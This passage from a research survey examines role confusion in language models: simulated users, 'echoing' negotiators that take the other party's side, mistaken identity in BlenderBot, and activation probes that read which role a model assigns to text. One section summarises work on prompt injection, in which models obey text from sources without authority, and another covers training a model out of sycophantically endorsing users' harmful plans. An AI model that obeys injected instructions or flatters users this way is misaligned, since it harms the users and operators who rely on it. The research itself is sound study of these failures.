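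This test favours poor models, because a reply fails only if it names one or two of the answer choices, so an irrelevant reply passes. The chat-tuned 1B model may have stayed in the user's role more often only because it was worse at answering questions. This flaw is less likely to explain the difference between the two UserLM models, since the 8B model did better on all six of the study's measures of behaviour.

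For another of those measures, Naous and colleagues compared the points where each model emitted the end-of-conversation token with the points where people had left. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's endings that were right with the share of real endings it caught. UserLM-1b scored 56.8 out of 100 and UserLM-8b scored 63.5. The two chat-tuned Llama models scored about 3.5, even though they had been instructed to use the token. Training on examples that contained the token made far more difference than the extra 7 billion parameters.

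### The filters around UserLM-8b

Naous and colleagues tested whether a more realistic simulated user makes a harder test for an assistant. Their simulated users brought 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o, ten times each. GPT-4o solved 74.6 percent when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. Most of the drop came from maths, where the score fell from 85 to 46 percent. In those conversations, UserLM-8b passed on only 76.5 percent of the facts in the problem, against 97.1 percent for GPT-4o. Real users leave things out too, but an assistant can't solve a problem when a necessary number is missing, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that UserLM-8b is the more realistic user.

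Naous and colleagues found that UserLM-8b also needed four filters in this experiment to produce good enough messages. They stopped it from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here", blocked the end-of-conversation token, rejected messages shorter than 3 or longer than 25 words, and rejected exact copies of earlier messages or of the task. They attribute the need for these filters to the model's small size and expect that a larger model would need them less.

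That explanation is untested, because they trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters. Two of the filters, blocking the ending and limiting the length, also kept the conversation going over several turns, which the experiment required. Copying is the more interesting fault, because it also appears in much larger Qwen3.5 models. With greedy decoding, Qwen3.5-27B copied the original question on every maths problem. UserLM-8b was trained differently, so the two cases aren't strictly comparable, but size alone evidently doesn't prevent copying.

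In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared UserLM-8b with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, which they instructed to act as users. They measured how far each model's simulated conversations differed from 1,000 real ones, on a scale where 0 means that categories occur equally often in both sets and 100 means that the sets share no categories. For the kinds of feedback users gave, UserLM-8b scored 6.7 and the other models scored between 25.4 and 45.4. The users simulated by the other models were more easily pleased than real users.

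Some of this advantage may arise because part of the test set comes from the same collection of conversations as UserLM-8b's training data. Liu and colleagues also kept the filters, and UserLM-8b wrote 90 words per conversation, while real users wrote 150. The limit of 25 words per message probably explains some of that gap.

### Which header should the simulated user have?

When a chat-tuned model plays a user, the program can store the model's lines under the user header, which matches the part it is playing, or swap the roles, so that the simulated user's lines appear as "assistant" and the real assistant's replies appear as "user".

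Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 kept to the user's part better with the roles swapped. This makes sense because their chat interface returns each new message as the assistant's. Without the swap, the model would write its next line as the assistant even though all its previous lines were labelled as the user's. With the swap, all its lines are labelled as the assistant's, and the other party is the "user" it learned to respond to.

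The same arrangement didn't work well with Gemma 3. Liu and colleagues got better results by leaving the roles unswapped and ending with a user turn that instructed the model to write the next message. They mention this as a detail of their setup and report no rates for either arrangement, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The effect of the role labels is easy to measure with a small local model. The tester can run the same conversations with the roles swapped and unswapped, and count how often the simulated user starts to help the assistant. Someone who tries only one arrangement may blame the model for a fault caused by the labels.

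### What a fair comparison of sizes needs

The models in most of the comparisons above differ in more than size. UserLM-1b started from a different release of Llama than UserLM-8b. Qwen3.5's three largest models use only some of their parameters for each token. The 35B-A3B model uses about 3 billion, and its follow-up rate on IFBench was lower than that of any smaller model in the family. Whether it is a large model depends on whether one counts all its parameters or only those used for each token.

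Tabacof and Joglekar explain these problems clearly in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, a study of four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. They trained each size by reinforcement learning to act as a seller, then had it bargain with other language models over 1,152 deals. The smallest model has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters but stores 5.1 billion, and the next has 4.5 billion effective parameters but stores 8.0 billion. These two also have a different architecture from the 12B and 31B models, so a difference in results between the 4.5B and 12B models could come from size or architecture.

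The models' templates also differ. With reasoning turned off, the template of the two larger models adds an empty reasoning section after the assistant header, and the smaller models' template doesn't. The generation prompt is 14 tokens long for the larger models and 10 for the smaller ones. Using one template for all four would remove this difference, but the smaller models would then start their replies after a pattern that was absent from their fine-tuning. Tabacof and Joglekar kept each model's own template and compared each trained seller mainly with the untrained version of the same size, which used the same template.

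Training every model with the same settings can also make a comparison between sizes unfair. At one learning rate, training raised the 4.5B model's score by 0.023 on a scale from −0.3 to 1, and the 31B model's by 0.078. At three times that rate, the 4.5B model gained 0.089 and the 31B model 0.080. Someone who tried only the lower rate would have concluded that the small model learned much less than the large one.

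The study comes closest to a count of run-ons by model size. Tabacof and Joglekar looked for template markers in the text that buyers read and found none for any seller. The sellers based on the two smaller models wrote roughly 70,000 turns, so a small model with the right template and settings can keep markers out of the visible text over many turns. But serving software normally stops at the end-of-turn token and removes it from the text, so the check can't show how often the model would have missed that token or what it would have written next.

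Tabacof and Joglekar also used a program to count sellers that opened a used-car negotiation in the buyer's voice. They warn against comparing model sizes on these counts, which depend on how broadly the program defines that voice. Among the untrained models, it flagged 87.5 percent of openings at 2.3B, 89.1 percent at 4.5B, 46.9 percent at 12B and 27.3 percent at 31B. It also flagged 57.8 percent of the openings by Claude Sonnet 5, a large commercial model, which suggests that the definition is very broad.

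Comparisons within one size are safer. Two versions of the 31B seller, trained at different learning rates and for different lengths of time, had rates of 14.1 and 78.1 percent. That gap is wider than the gap between any two untrained models of different sizes.

Nobody appears to have published rates of run-ons or invented user turns for several sizes of model, each with its correct template. A good comparison would use at least three sizes of one architecture from the same release. With the stop condition off, the tester would measure how likely each model is to stop after its own answers to the same prompts. Since larger models may write longer or clearer answers, the tester should also measure how likely each model is to stop after the same set of prepared replies.

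A tester needs about 2,300 independent prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1 percent and 2 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the comparison includes fine-tuning, each size also needs its own learning-rate search and several training runs, because one run per size isn't enough to separate the effect of size from chance.

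## Models that take the other party's part

Tabacof and Joglekar's seller models left no template markers in their messages, but many of them seemed to open a car sale speaking as the buyer. When a model writes a well-formed turn as the wrong party, anyone looking for the cause has to look beyond the template and stop list to the prompt that gives the model its role, the other party's messages and the replies that training rewarded.

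### Mistaken identity in a role-playing game

Models confused their own role with their partner's before chat templates existed. *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek et al., 2021) examined BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter conversational model from Facebook, fine-tuned on about 8,500 conversations from a fantasy game called LIGHT. Each player in LIGHT receives a character's name and description, the partner's name and a description of the setting. In one conversation, the model played a guest in a barn. When its partner, a thief, said he meant no harm, it answered, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!" In another, it played a kitchen helper talking to a hunter and called itself "just a poor hunter". When generating that last word, it gave "hunter" a probability of 0.39 and "helper" 0.12.

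Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version of the model and marked every reply in which it mistook its own identity. The original version made this mistake in 6.45 percent of its replies, compared with 1.34 percent for people playing the same game, and at least once in 35.1 percent of its conversations. LIGHT conversations average about 13 messages, or 6.5 from each side, so if mistakes were independent at this rate, about 35 percent of conversations (1 − 0.9355^6.5) would contain at least one. The mistakes therefore seem to have been spread evenly over the conversations, with no sign that one led to more.

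The original version could read only the last 128 tokens, so the description of its character soon fell outside that limit. A version with room for the whole description and conversation did no better, although the short limit had seemed a likely cause of the problem. Shuster and colleagues then tried several other remedies.

| Change to the model | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
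|---|---|---|
| None (reads 128 tokens) | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Reads 1,024 tokens | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| A classifier picks the best of several replies | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| Training penalises out-of-character words | 10.51% | 43.0% |
| Training also asks the model to name the speaker | 10.00% | 49.0% |
| Reads its character's profile again (1,024 tokens) | 4.00% | 23.8% |
| Reads the profile again, and a classifier picks the reply (128 tokens) | 2.23% | 14.7% |

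The classifier takes a conversation and a possible reply and estimates which character would have said the reply. The best version identified the right character out of 427 about 89 percent of the time. Using the classifier alone helped only a little, perhaps because the candidate replies were too similar.

Having the model read the profile again worked better. Shuster and colleagues changed the part of the model that writes the reply so that, after attending to the whole input, it attended again to the character's description and the two names. In one example they examined, the unmodified model had paid almost no attention to the names. Combining both remedies reduced mistaken identity by 65 percent. Each row covers 100 conversations, so differences of a few points between rows could be chance, but a fall from 35.1 to 14.7 percent of conversations is too large to be chance.

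The most puzzling result came from the version that learned to name the speaker, which could pick the right character from its internal representations 87 percent of the time but mistook its own identity more often than before. A model can evidently hold information about who is speaking without using it to write, so the signals described in the next chapter do not measure behaviour.

### Customers who start selling

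Today's chat models are several years newer than BlenderBot and might do better. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoing* with two models talking to each other. They use "echoing" for cases where a model abandons its assigned identity and takes on its partner's. Three of the researchers later ran the test in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*.

In most of the conversations, one model acted for a customer and another for a seller in a hotel booking, a car sale or a company's purchase of supplies. Each had private instructions, goals and software tools, and received only the other's messages. A hotel customer, for example, had a budget of $150 a night and gained a point for every dollar saved. Shekkizhar and colleagues paired each of 22 customers with each of three sellers, and collected more than 2,500 conversations from the 66 configurations. Some of the 22 customers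 were the same model at different reasoning settings.

One customer, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted a room at $140 and gave the name John Smith. After the hotel confirmed the booking, the customer replied, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and said it looked forward to welcoming him. In a car sale, the customer offered to include a backup camera and named a price, as if it owned the car, and the seller agreed. A check on whether the parties reached a deal would have missed both failures. About 93 percent of all conversations ended successfully, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those.

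GPT-4o judged whether a party in each conversation had changed sides, which one, and in which message. It agreed with human reviewers in 91.1 percent of cases (kappa 0.822). In the reviewers' sample, which had roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, about 13 percent of the flags were wrong. That share is probably higher for models that rarely echo. The measured rate of echoing also depends on the judge. On another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0 percent of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46.2 percent. The study is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one of them will fail.

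Echoing rates varied with the model and the kind of deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 percent of conversations in every kind of deal, while GPT-5 did so in 2 to 10 percent. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 17 percent when buying supplies to 58 percent when buying a car. Reasoning before each reply made little difference, with average rates of 32.8 percent with reasoning and 37.7 percent without.

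On average, echoing began at turn 7.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to its instructions may fade as the conversation grows. But these conversations usually ended after nine or ten turns, so turn 7 or 8 is also when the parties close the deal. The seller then writes a confirmation, which the customer can imitate. Mr Smith's booking fits this explanation at least as well as the first. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by making the parties haggle for longer, which should delay echoing if the closing stage causes it.

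### Did training favour the seller's side?

Models playing customers switched roles more often than models playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues think this comes from training, in which models usually play the business serving a person and almost never the person being served. A model playing a customer may therefore drift back to the role it was trained in.

Some of the models' written reasoning supports this. After the hotel confirmed a booking, one model playing the customer reasoned that "the user", meaning the hotel, wouldn't care about the customer's score and that it should wrap up politely. If the software stores the hotel's messages under the user header, as chat software normally does, the customer's own messages go under the assistant header, where the model has learned to write helpful service replies. Liu and colleagues' trouble with swapped roles in simulated conversations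 also suggests that these labels matter.

The comparison between customers and sellers is weak evidence, though, because the difference between them is partly a difference between models. The three sellers were strong models that the researchers describe as rarely echoing, while the 22 customers included some that echoed constantly. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers also seemed to take the customer's part, though the count was loose.

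The wording of the prompts may have contributed. All three versions of the hotel customer's prompt begin "You are a customer agent", a phrase easily confused with "customer service agent", and the prompt later mentions a commission. A better test would call one party "the guest" and the other "the hotel", and have the same model play both in turn. Nobody outside the companies can check the explanation directly against the training data of GPT-4o or Gemini.

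### Echoing and model size

In the three kinds of deal, the study's only small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, echoed in 11.5 percent of conversations, and the 70-billion-parameter version in 9.1 percent. Both rates are below those of many larger commercial models, so a small number of parameters doesn't by itself make a model change sides often.

It is unclear whether size makes some difference within the Llama family. If 2,500 conversations were split evenly among 22 customers, each would have about 114, and with so few, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2.4 points more than half the time. Leaving out unfinished conversations could also make a weak model look better, if it often fails to complete a deal and would have echoed in some of those attempts.

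Most models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, never echoed in the medical conversations, in which one model played a patient and another a doctor. GPT-5 echoed in 2 percent of these conversations, the Gemini models in 15 to 18 percent and the small Llama in 30 percent. In the example that Shekkizhar and colleagues print, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the patient interprets its own blood sugar readings and tells the doctor, "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like".

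The smaller Llama did much worse than the larger one here, but the 30 percent figure may come from as few as 30 conversations. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent. It would take a few hundred conversations with each model, including unfinished ones, to tell whether the smaller one is worse at playing a patient.

### A model that answers as the injured party

Further training can produce the same kind of failure in a small model that rarely showed it before. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 not to side automatically with users who describe a conflict. The model names other people the user's behaviour affects, then writes ten possible replies. A frozen copy of the model judges whether each of those people, and the user, would accept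 each reply. Training then favours replies that everyone would accept over replies that someone would reject.

For example, a user asks whether it's all right to have an AI write reviews of research papers. This affects the people who wrote the papers, among others, and a model could reply by asking whether the user owes it to fellow researchers to read their work.

As intended, the training reduced the share of clear verdicts that endorsed a user's announced plan to cause harm, from 52.3 to 2.8 percent. But the model sometimes answered as a character in the user's story, for instance by describing how the user had hurt its feelings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a judge model to measure this behavior on 1,000 prompts of each kind, before and after an extra round of training meant to remove it.

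| Prompts | Before the extra round (95% interval) | After the extra round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3.4% (2.4–4.7%) | 0.6% (0.3–1.3%) |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | 26.7% (24.1–29.5%) | 4.9% (3.7–6.4%) |

They suspect that the training objective caused the confusion. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, the model minimises

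L = −log σ(β · [log r(y₊) − log r(y₋)]) − (α / |y₊|) · log p(y₊ | x).

Here r(y) is the probability of a reply under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets the strength of the comparison, and |y₊| is the number of tokens in the preferred reply. The first part of the formula rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one. The second part, with weight α, rewards it for giving the preferred reply a high probability, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

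Confusion generally increased with α. On a separate set of advice questions, the rate was 0.6 percent at α = 0, 1.8 percent at 0.5 and 12.9 percent at 0.8. The 0.6 percent rate suggests that the original model rarely answered as a character.

A more specific possible explanation is how the candidate replies were produced. To get some replies that disagreed with the user, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prompted the model to answer from the perspective of each person affected. A reply in the voice of a betrayed girlfriend could therefore be preferred, and the second part of the formula would train the model to write in her voice. If this happened, the error resembles the one in Sheshadri and colleagues' data, where user turns were used in place of good assistant replies.

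Neither explanation is certain. At α = 0 the training also did much less to stop the model from siding with users, so a higher α may have strengthened every effect of the training, including the confusion. A direct test would keep α at 0.5 and remove the replies written from other people's perspectives. If the confusion disappeared, those replies would be the cause.

For the extra round, the model wrote ten new replies to each prompt. The frozen copy classified each reply as coming from an assistant or from a character in the story, and training favoured the assistant's replies. This removed about 82 percent of the confusion on both kinds of prompt. It seems to have had few side effects. The model endorsed harmful plans at almost the same rate before and after, and its score on a standard test of following instructions matched the original model's. However, it still wrote as the wrong speaker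 in about one in 20 replies to users with harmful intent.

### Can a model say who said what?

A model can stay in its own role and still attribute words to the wrong speaker. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, used ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to detect nine kinds of behaviour in chatbots' replies to students. For each kind, they read ChatGPT's reasoning in 40 cases where its label differed from the human annotators'. In about 4 percent of these cases, it had confused the speakers. For example, a student said that life was returning to normal after the pandemic, and the chatbot asked how long it would be until things were fully normal. ChatGPT attributed the student's remark to the chatbot and then labelled the chatbot's question a self-contradiction.

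This 4 percent is a share of the judge's disagreements with people, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT confused speakers overall. Still, a model used to count misattributions may make the same error itself. ChatGPT was also poor at finding replies in which a chatbot contradicted or misremembered what the user had said. Its F1 score was 18.6 out of 100, while two human annotators scored 48.8 against each other. Finch and colleagues suggest showing the judge one earlier turn at a time along with the reply, which would leave it fewer speakers to mix up, but they didn't test this.

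Pronouns may also cause confusion, because who "I" and "you" refer to depends on who is speaking. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, asked four large models 1,600 questions about "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". For example, "I" is the person reporting Peter's words in "Peter says that I am smart", but Peter himself in "Peter says, 'I am smart'". The questions came with a short story that made one reading more natural, and the models had to ignore the story whenever the grammar required the other reading.

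The four models interpreted "I" correctly 99 percent of the time without quotation marks. With quotation marks, three of them still averaged 89 percent or more, but DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17 percent when the story favoured the wrong reading. All four did worse with "you" and tended to follow the story rather than the grammar. None of the four is small, and the questions concern reported speech within a text, so the results don't show that a model confuses the user with itself. However, they suggest a useful test item for small models, in which a customer writes, "The other shop told me, 'You need new pads'", and the model is asked who needs the pads.

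Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on 25 open models in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*. They put the same message under the assistant, user or system header and asked the model who had written it. The model hadn't necessarily written the words under the assistant header, so the test measures whether it uses the label. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 used it fairly well, giving the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the message had the assistant's header and at most 0.07 otherwise.

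Only seven of the 25 models recognised their own messages in this way. One of the seven, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, is a small model, while five models with 27 to 36 billion parameters did not. Li and colleagues also graded each model on whether its internal representations set its own messages apart and whether it could recognise them. Size evidently helps only a little, since the grade rose somewhat with total parameters (a rank correlation of 0.42) but showed no relation to the number used for each token (0.09).

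In most of these conversations, the message in question came first, an unusual place for an assistant's reply. When it followed a user's request, five of 17 models recognised their own messages.

A model can correctly identify who wrote a message and still fail to act accordingly. Li and colleagues also had models play a guessing game in which a message announces that its writer has chosen the secret number. The model should invite the user to guess if it wrote the message, and guess if the user did. The 9-billion-parameter MiMo model could identify who had written a message, but the role it took in the game did not depend on the writer. Testers should therefore include some tasks that depend on who said something without asking about it, such as "Please order the part you recommended" after both parties have recommended one.

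Several people may also share the user role, as when a family talks to one device. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), which tests speech models, reports that open-source models made disproportionately many errors when a different person spoke the second of two turns. Speech models identify people partly by voice, so the finding may not apply to text chats, where the application can put each person's name at the start of their message.

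### Keeping a model to its own part

The easiest remedy is to state clearly whom the model represents, what that party wants and who the other party is. For the bicycle shop, the system message might read, "You are the shop. The user is a customer. You offer times and prices, and the customer accepts or declines them." In the echoing study, the strictest prompt for the model playing the hotel customer included the line "You represent the customer's interests only" and a statement that the hotel's revenue was not its concern. Such prompts are worth writing because they take little effort and helped some models modestly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in at least 64 percent of conversations.

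In a long conversation, repeating the description later may help. Some evidence comes from BlenderBot, which was changed internally to read its profile a second time. With a downloaded chat model, it is easier to put a reminder in the text, but this went badly when Shekkizhar and colleagues tried it in the echoing study. Every few turns, they added a reminder to the end of the model's own latest message. The model began to copy the reminder into its replies, and in one case wrote "You are a customer agent" just after speaking as the hotel.

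That failure is evidence against the reminder's placement as much as against the idea of using one. A reminder inside an assistant message becomes an example of how the assistant writes. A system message just before the model's next turn may be a safer place, though the echoing study did not test one. The developer should print the prompt string to check that the reminder is there, because Li and colleagues found that some templates drop a system message that follows a user turn. If deals go wrong mainly as they close, the reminder should come before the confirmation.

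A structured reply worked better in the echoing study. The model had to fill in two fields, first a short description of its own role and then its message, and the program passed on only the message. The model therefore wrote its message directly after words such as "customer booking a room." Echoing fell to an average of about 9 percent across GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4. The average excludes Gemini, whose software had trouble with the format, so it isn't a drop from Gemini's 70 percent. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not report the method's effect on Llama.

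A small model may fill in the format's fields badly, so a tester should count malformed replies as well as echoing. But the fields also let the program catch some role errors. If a model that should speak for the customer writes "hotel" in the first field, the program can reject the reply and ask for another before anyone sees it. It can't, however, catch a model that names the right role and then speaks for the other side.

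If the failure persists, the developer can retrain the model on pairs of replies to the same conversation, one in the right voice and one in the wrong voice, so that it learns to favour the right one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in their extra round of training and measured the effect on a current small chat model, whereas the echoing study did not test structured replies on such a model. The pairs are easy to make because the model can write and sort both replies itself, but a person should check a sample of the sorting.

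The method doesn't work with every kind of training. When Shuster and colleagues penalised out-of-character words, BlenderBot got worse. They think this happened because blocking some wrong words left too many others available. A contrasted pair also gives the model a complete reply to imitate. The two replies should be similar in length, politeness and content, so that the main difference is the voice. If every reply in the shop's voice also refuses a discount, the model may learn to refuse discounts and keep speaking as the customer.

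## Looking inside the model for who is speaking

A model that answers as the wrong party may have lost track of who is speaking, or it may have that information but fail to use it. A tester can't always tell which from the replies alone. With a downloaded model, the tester can also examine the activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

### How a role probe works

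A role probe is a simple classifier that infers from a model's activations which role the model assigns to a token. Ye and colleagues built theirs to study prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from a source that should have no authority over it. The probe's readings predicted how often models obeyed such text.

In ordinary conversations, a speaker's role goes together with many other features of the text. Users ask short questions and make typing errors, while assistants write long, polite answers. A classifier trained on activations from these conversations to separate user tokens from assistant tokens could get nearly every token right by detecting questions, without learning anything about the role header. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that this would have made their later experiments meaningless,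 since those experiments use text whose header conflicts with its style.

They therefore kept the text the same and changed only the tags around it:

1. They took passages with no particular speaker, such as web pages, from collections that developers use for pretraining.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy inside the tags for one role: system, user, private reasoning, assistant or tool output.
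3. They ran the model on every copy and recorded the activations for the passage's own tokens, leaving out the tags.
4. For each layer they studied, they trained a classifier to predict the role from a single token's activation.

The 250 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, gave 1,250 sequences and about 1.28 million tokens per model. The text before the word "class" is the same in the user and assistant copies except for the tags, so any consistent difference in the word's activations must come from the tags.

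Position could still have revealed the role, because in many reasoning models the final answer comes after a reasoning section. To control for this, Ye and colleagues put random text of varying length into that section and added the same amount to the start of the other copies.

The classifier is a multinomial logistic regression. For an activation h, it computes a score for each role r and turns the scores into probabilities:

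P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ),

where the weights w and b come from training and the sum runs over all the roles. The Userness of a token t is P(user | hₜ). If there were only two roles and the user's score was 2 points higher, Userness would be 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent. Ye and colleagues define a corresponding reading for each of the other roles.

A probe is accepted only if it is accurate on neutral passages it has not seen and also identifies the roles in real conversations, which it never saw in training.

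### One conversation with three sets of tags

The first experiment used a short conversation between a user and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. It applied the probe to the conversation once with the correct tags, once with no tags, and once with all the text inside a single pair of user tags. For each piece of text, the table gives the average probe reading for its original role.

| Original text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
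|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning, read as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's messages, read as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The assistant's answers, read as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The middle column is the surprising one, because the probe had learned only the effect of tags and should have had nothing to detect without them. In the last column, most of the text had the wrong tags, yet the reasoning had a Userness of only 2 percent.

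The way a text is written must therefore affect the activations much as the tags do. Even small details can matter. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning begins immediately after a marker, so a first word "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a line. Only the version without the space strongly raises the reading for reasoning.

A single conversation is a small sample, even if it contains many tokens. Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models with the human messages from 200 real conversations. Each model wrote its own replies, so the probe was applied to text in that model's usual style. The researchers then put each whole conversation inside tool tags, which normally mark data from a program.

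| Model | User text, Userness: correct tags | User text, Userness: tool tags | Assistant text, read as assistant: correct tags | Assistant text, read as assistant: tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

Under tool tags, the readings fell by only 2 to 12 percentage points. They would have been close to zero if the tags had determined the readings. The tags had some effect in every model, but much less than the style did.

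### What the readings do and don't establish

Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style both affect the same internal signal, and that style usually has the stronger effect when they conflict. The results support this for the signal that the probe measures, but they don't show that the model has lost the information in the tags.

An activation contains thousands of numbers, and a linear probe computes only a few weighted sums of them. Style could dominate those sums even if the tag leaves a clear trace elsewhere in the activation. One could look for this trace by training a second probe on real conversations in which a random half of the messages have the wrong tags. Style would then no longer predict the tag, so a probe could recover the tag only by using something else.

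Behaviour suggests that at least some models retain the tags. In Li and colleagues' test, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model used the header to identify who had written a message. The message was the same each time, so its style can't explain the result.

A reading of 85 percent is the average probability that the classifier gave to tokens whose activations resembled those of web text inside reasoning tags. It doesn't measure how sure the model is of anything. The classifier's probabilities can also be badly calibrated on conversation, which differs from the web text it was trained on.

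The readings are somewhat related to behaviour. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the user's instruction conflicted with one in the system message. They used the ratio of the system reading to Userness, measured before the model replied, to predict which instruction it would follow. Given one random case where the model followed the user's instruction and one where it did not, the ratio ranked the two correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the number of tokens and 50 percent for guessing.

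In gpt-oss-20b, the reading for the system role depended mostly on position. Untagged text at the start of a string scored close to 100 percent, and the score fell steadily after that. A correctly tagged system message 100 tokens into the string scored about 5 percent. A reminder placed in a system message late in a bicycle shop's conversation may therefore have less effect than the same words at the start. Ye and colleagues tested this in only one model and note that developers train models on system messages in very different ways, so a reminder is best judged by measuring its effect on the replies.

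The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, although Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. All the models Ye and colleagues tested separated user from assistant well. Fewer had such a clear signal for reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b's was unusually clear. For someone with a small model, the user and assistant readings are the important ones, and they are also more dependable than the reasoning readings.

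### Assistant, roleplay and story in a small model

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines a small model, the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 3, to find what changes inside it when it speaks as the default assistant, plays a character, or writes a story with characters.

They used sparse autoencoders, which don't need a list of roles to begin with. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection, here about 65,000:

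h ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ,

where b is a constant, dⱼ is a direction and aⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most directions at any one token. Danilov and colleagues call a direction together with its strength a feature. Many features correspond to something that a person can recognise, such as dogs or teaching.

The model replied to 42,500 prompts, most of them emotional messages from a user. In the roleplay prompts, it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. Danilov and colleagues recorded the features at three depths, on the five tokens between the user's message and the reply and on the words "you" and "I". They dropped features that were rare, equally active in every setting, or tied to the exact wording of the prompt. At the middle depth, this left 225 of 31,357 features.

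To find out what a feature does, they added its direction to the activations or subtracted it while the model answered 12 test prompts. A second language model then described how the answers changed. A person's labels confirmed about 90 percent of the effects it reported, and it missed about 2 percent of the effects the person found.

The main finding is that roleplay characters, unlike characters in stories, keep a core of features associated with the assistant. One feature makes the model comfort the user and validate their feelings. It was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the default assistant and each of the four roleplay characters, including the dog. In the stories, the features that bring out the assistant had almost disappeared by the middle depth.

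This suggests that a model playing a customer may add the customer to the assistant instead of replacing it, and so keep the habit of offering help. That would fit the cases of echoing in which customers began to speak for the hotel. Danilov and colleagues found a feature that makes characters repeatedly ask whether they can help, but their study had no customers and they didn't check whether any character changed sides. A direct test would be to record such features during a negotiation and check whether they become more active just before the customer starts to sell.

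Two other features, both at the earliest depth, distinguish speaking as a character from describing one. The first was active in 91 to 100 percent of the roleplay samples and in all the requested stories, but in only 7.7 percent of the assistant's replies. When Danilov and colleagues subtracted both features, the model tended to write as an assistant attempting the task, introducing the character from outside. They use the term "Immersive Simulation Mode" for the state in which these features are active.

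The default assistant sometimes entered this state without being asked to. The second feature was active in 4.3 percent of its replies overall, but in 23 percent when the user expressed stress and 16.2 percent when the user expressed anger. Some of these replies became theatrical and included stage directions. In longer conversations, Gemma entered the state immediately, whereas Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. Test prompts for a small model should therefore include some from upset users, since these may trigger a failure that calm prompts don't.

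A large enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output, so Danilov and colleagues also tried 50 random directions at each depth. None of them brought out the assistant as the selected features did. The exact counts are less certain because they depend on the chosen thresholds and on judgements about how to label each feature. The replies were also only 50 tokens long.

The study's larger gap on role confusion is that the model never wrote the user's turn. The five boundary tokens come before a reply, while a run-on begins at the end of one. The study describes how a small model represents the character it is playing, but not whether it keeps that character separate from the user.

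### An 8-billion-parameter model that recognises its own writing

A chat model might also keep track of who is speaking by recognising its own writing style. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written each one. They counted how often it gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a person's text for the same task, which would be 50 percent of the time if it were guessing.

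| Kind of text | Chat-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of news articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and facts drawn from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of existing passages | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat-tuned model did better than chance on every kind of text except the Wikipedia ones, where the difference from chance could easily be luck. The base model did no better than chance on any of them. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat-tuned model recognised its own output by using experience of it gained during tuning.

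The model may be recognising the style of chat models in general. In another test, it had to pick which of two texts it had written, and it used their length as a clue. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed the texts to the same length, it could still tell its own from a person's, but hardly from those of other chat models.

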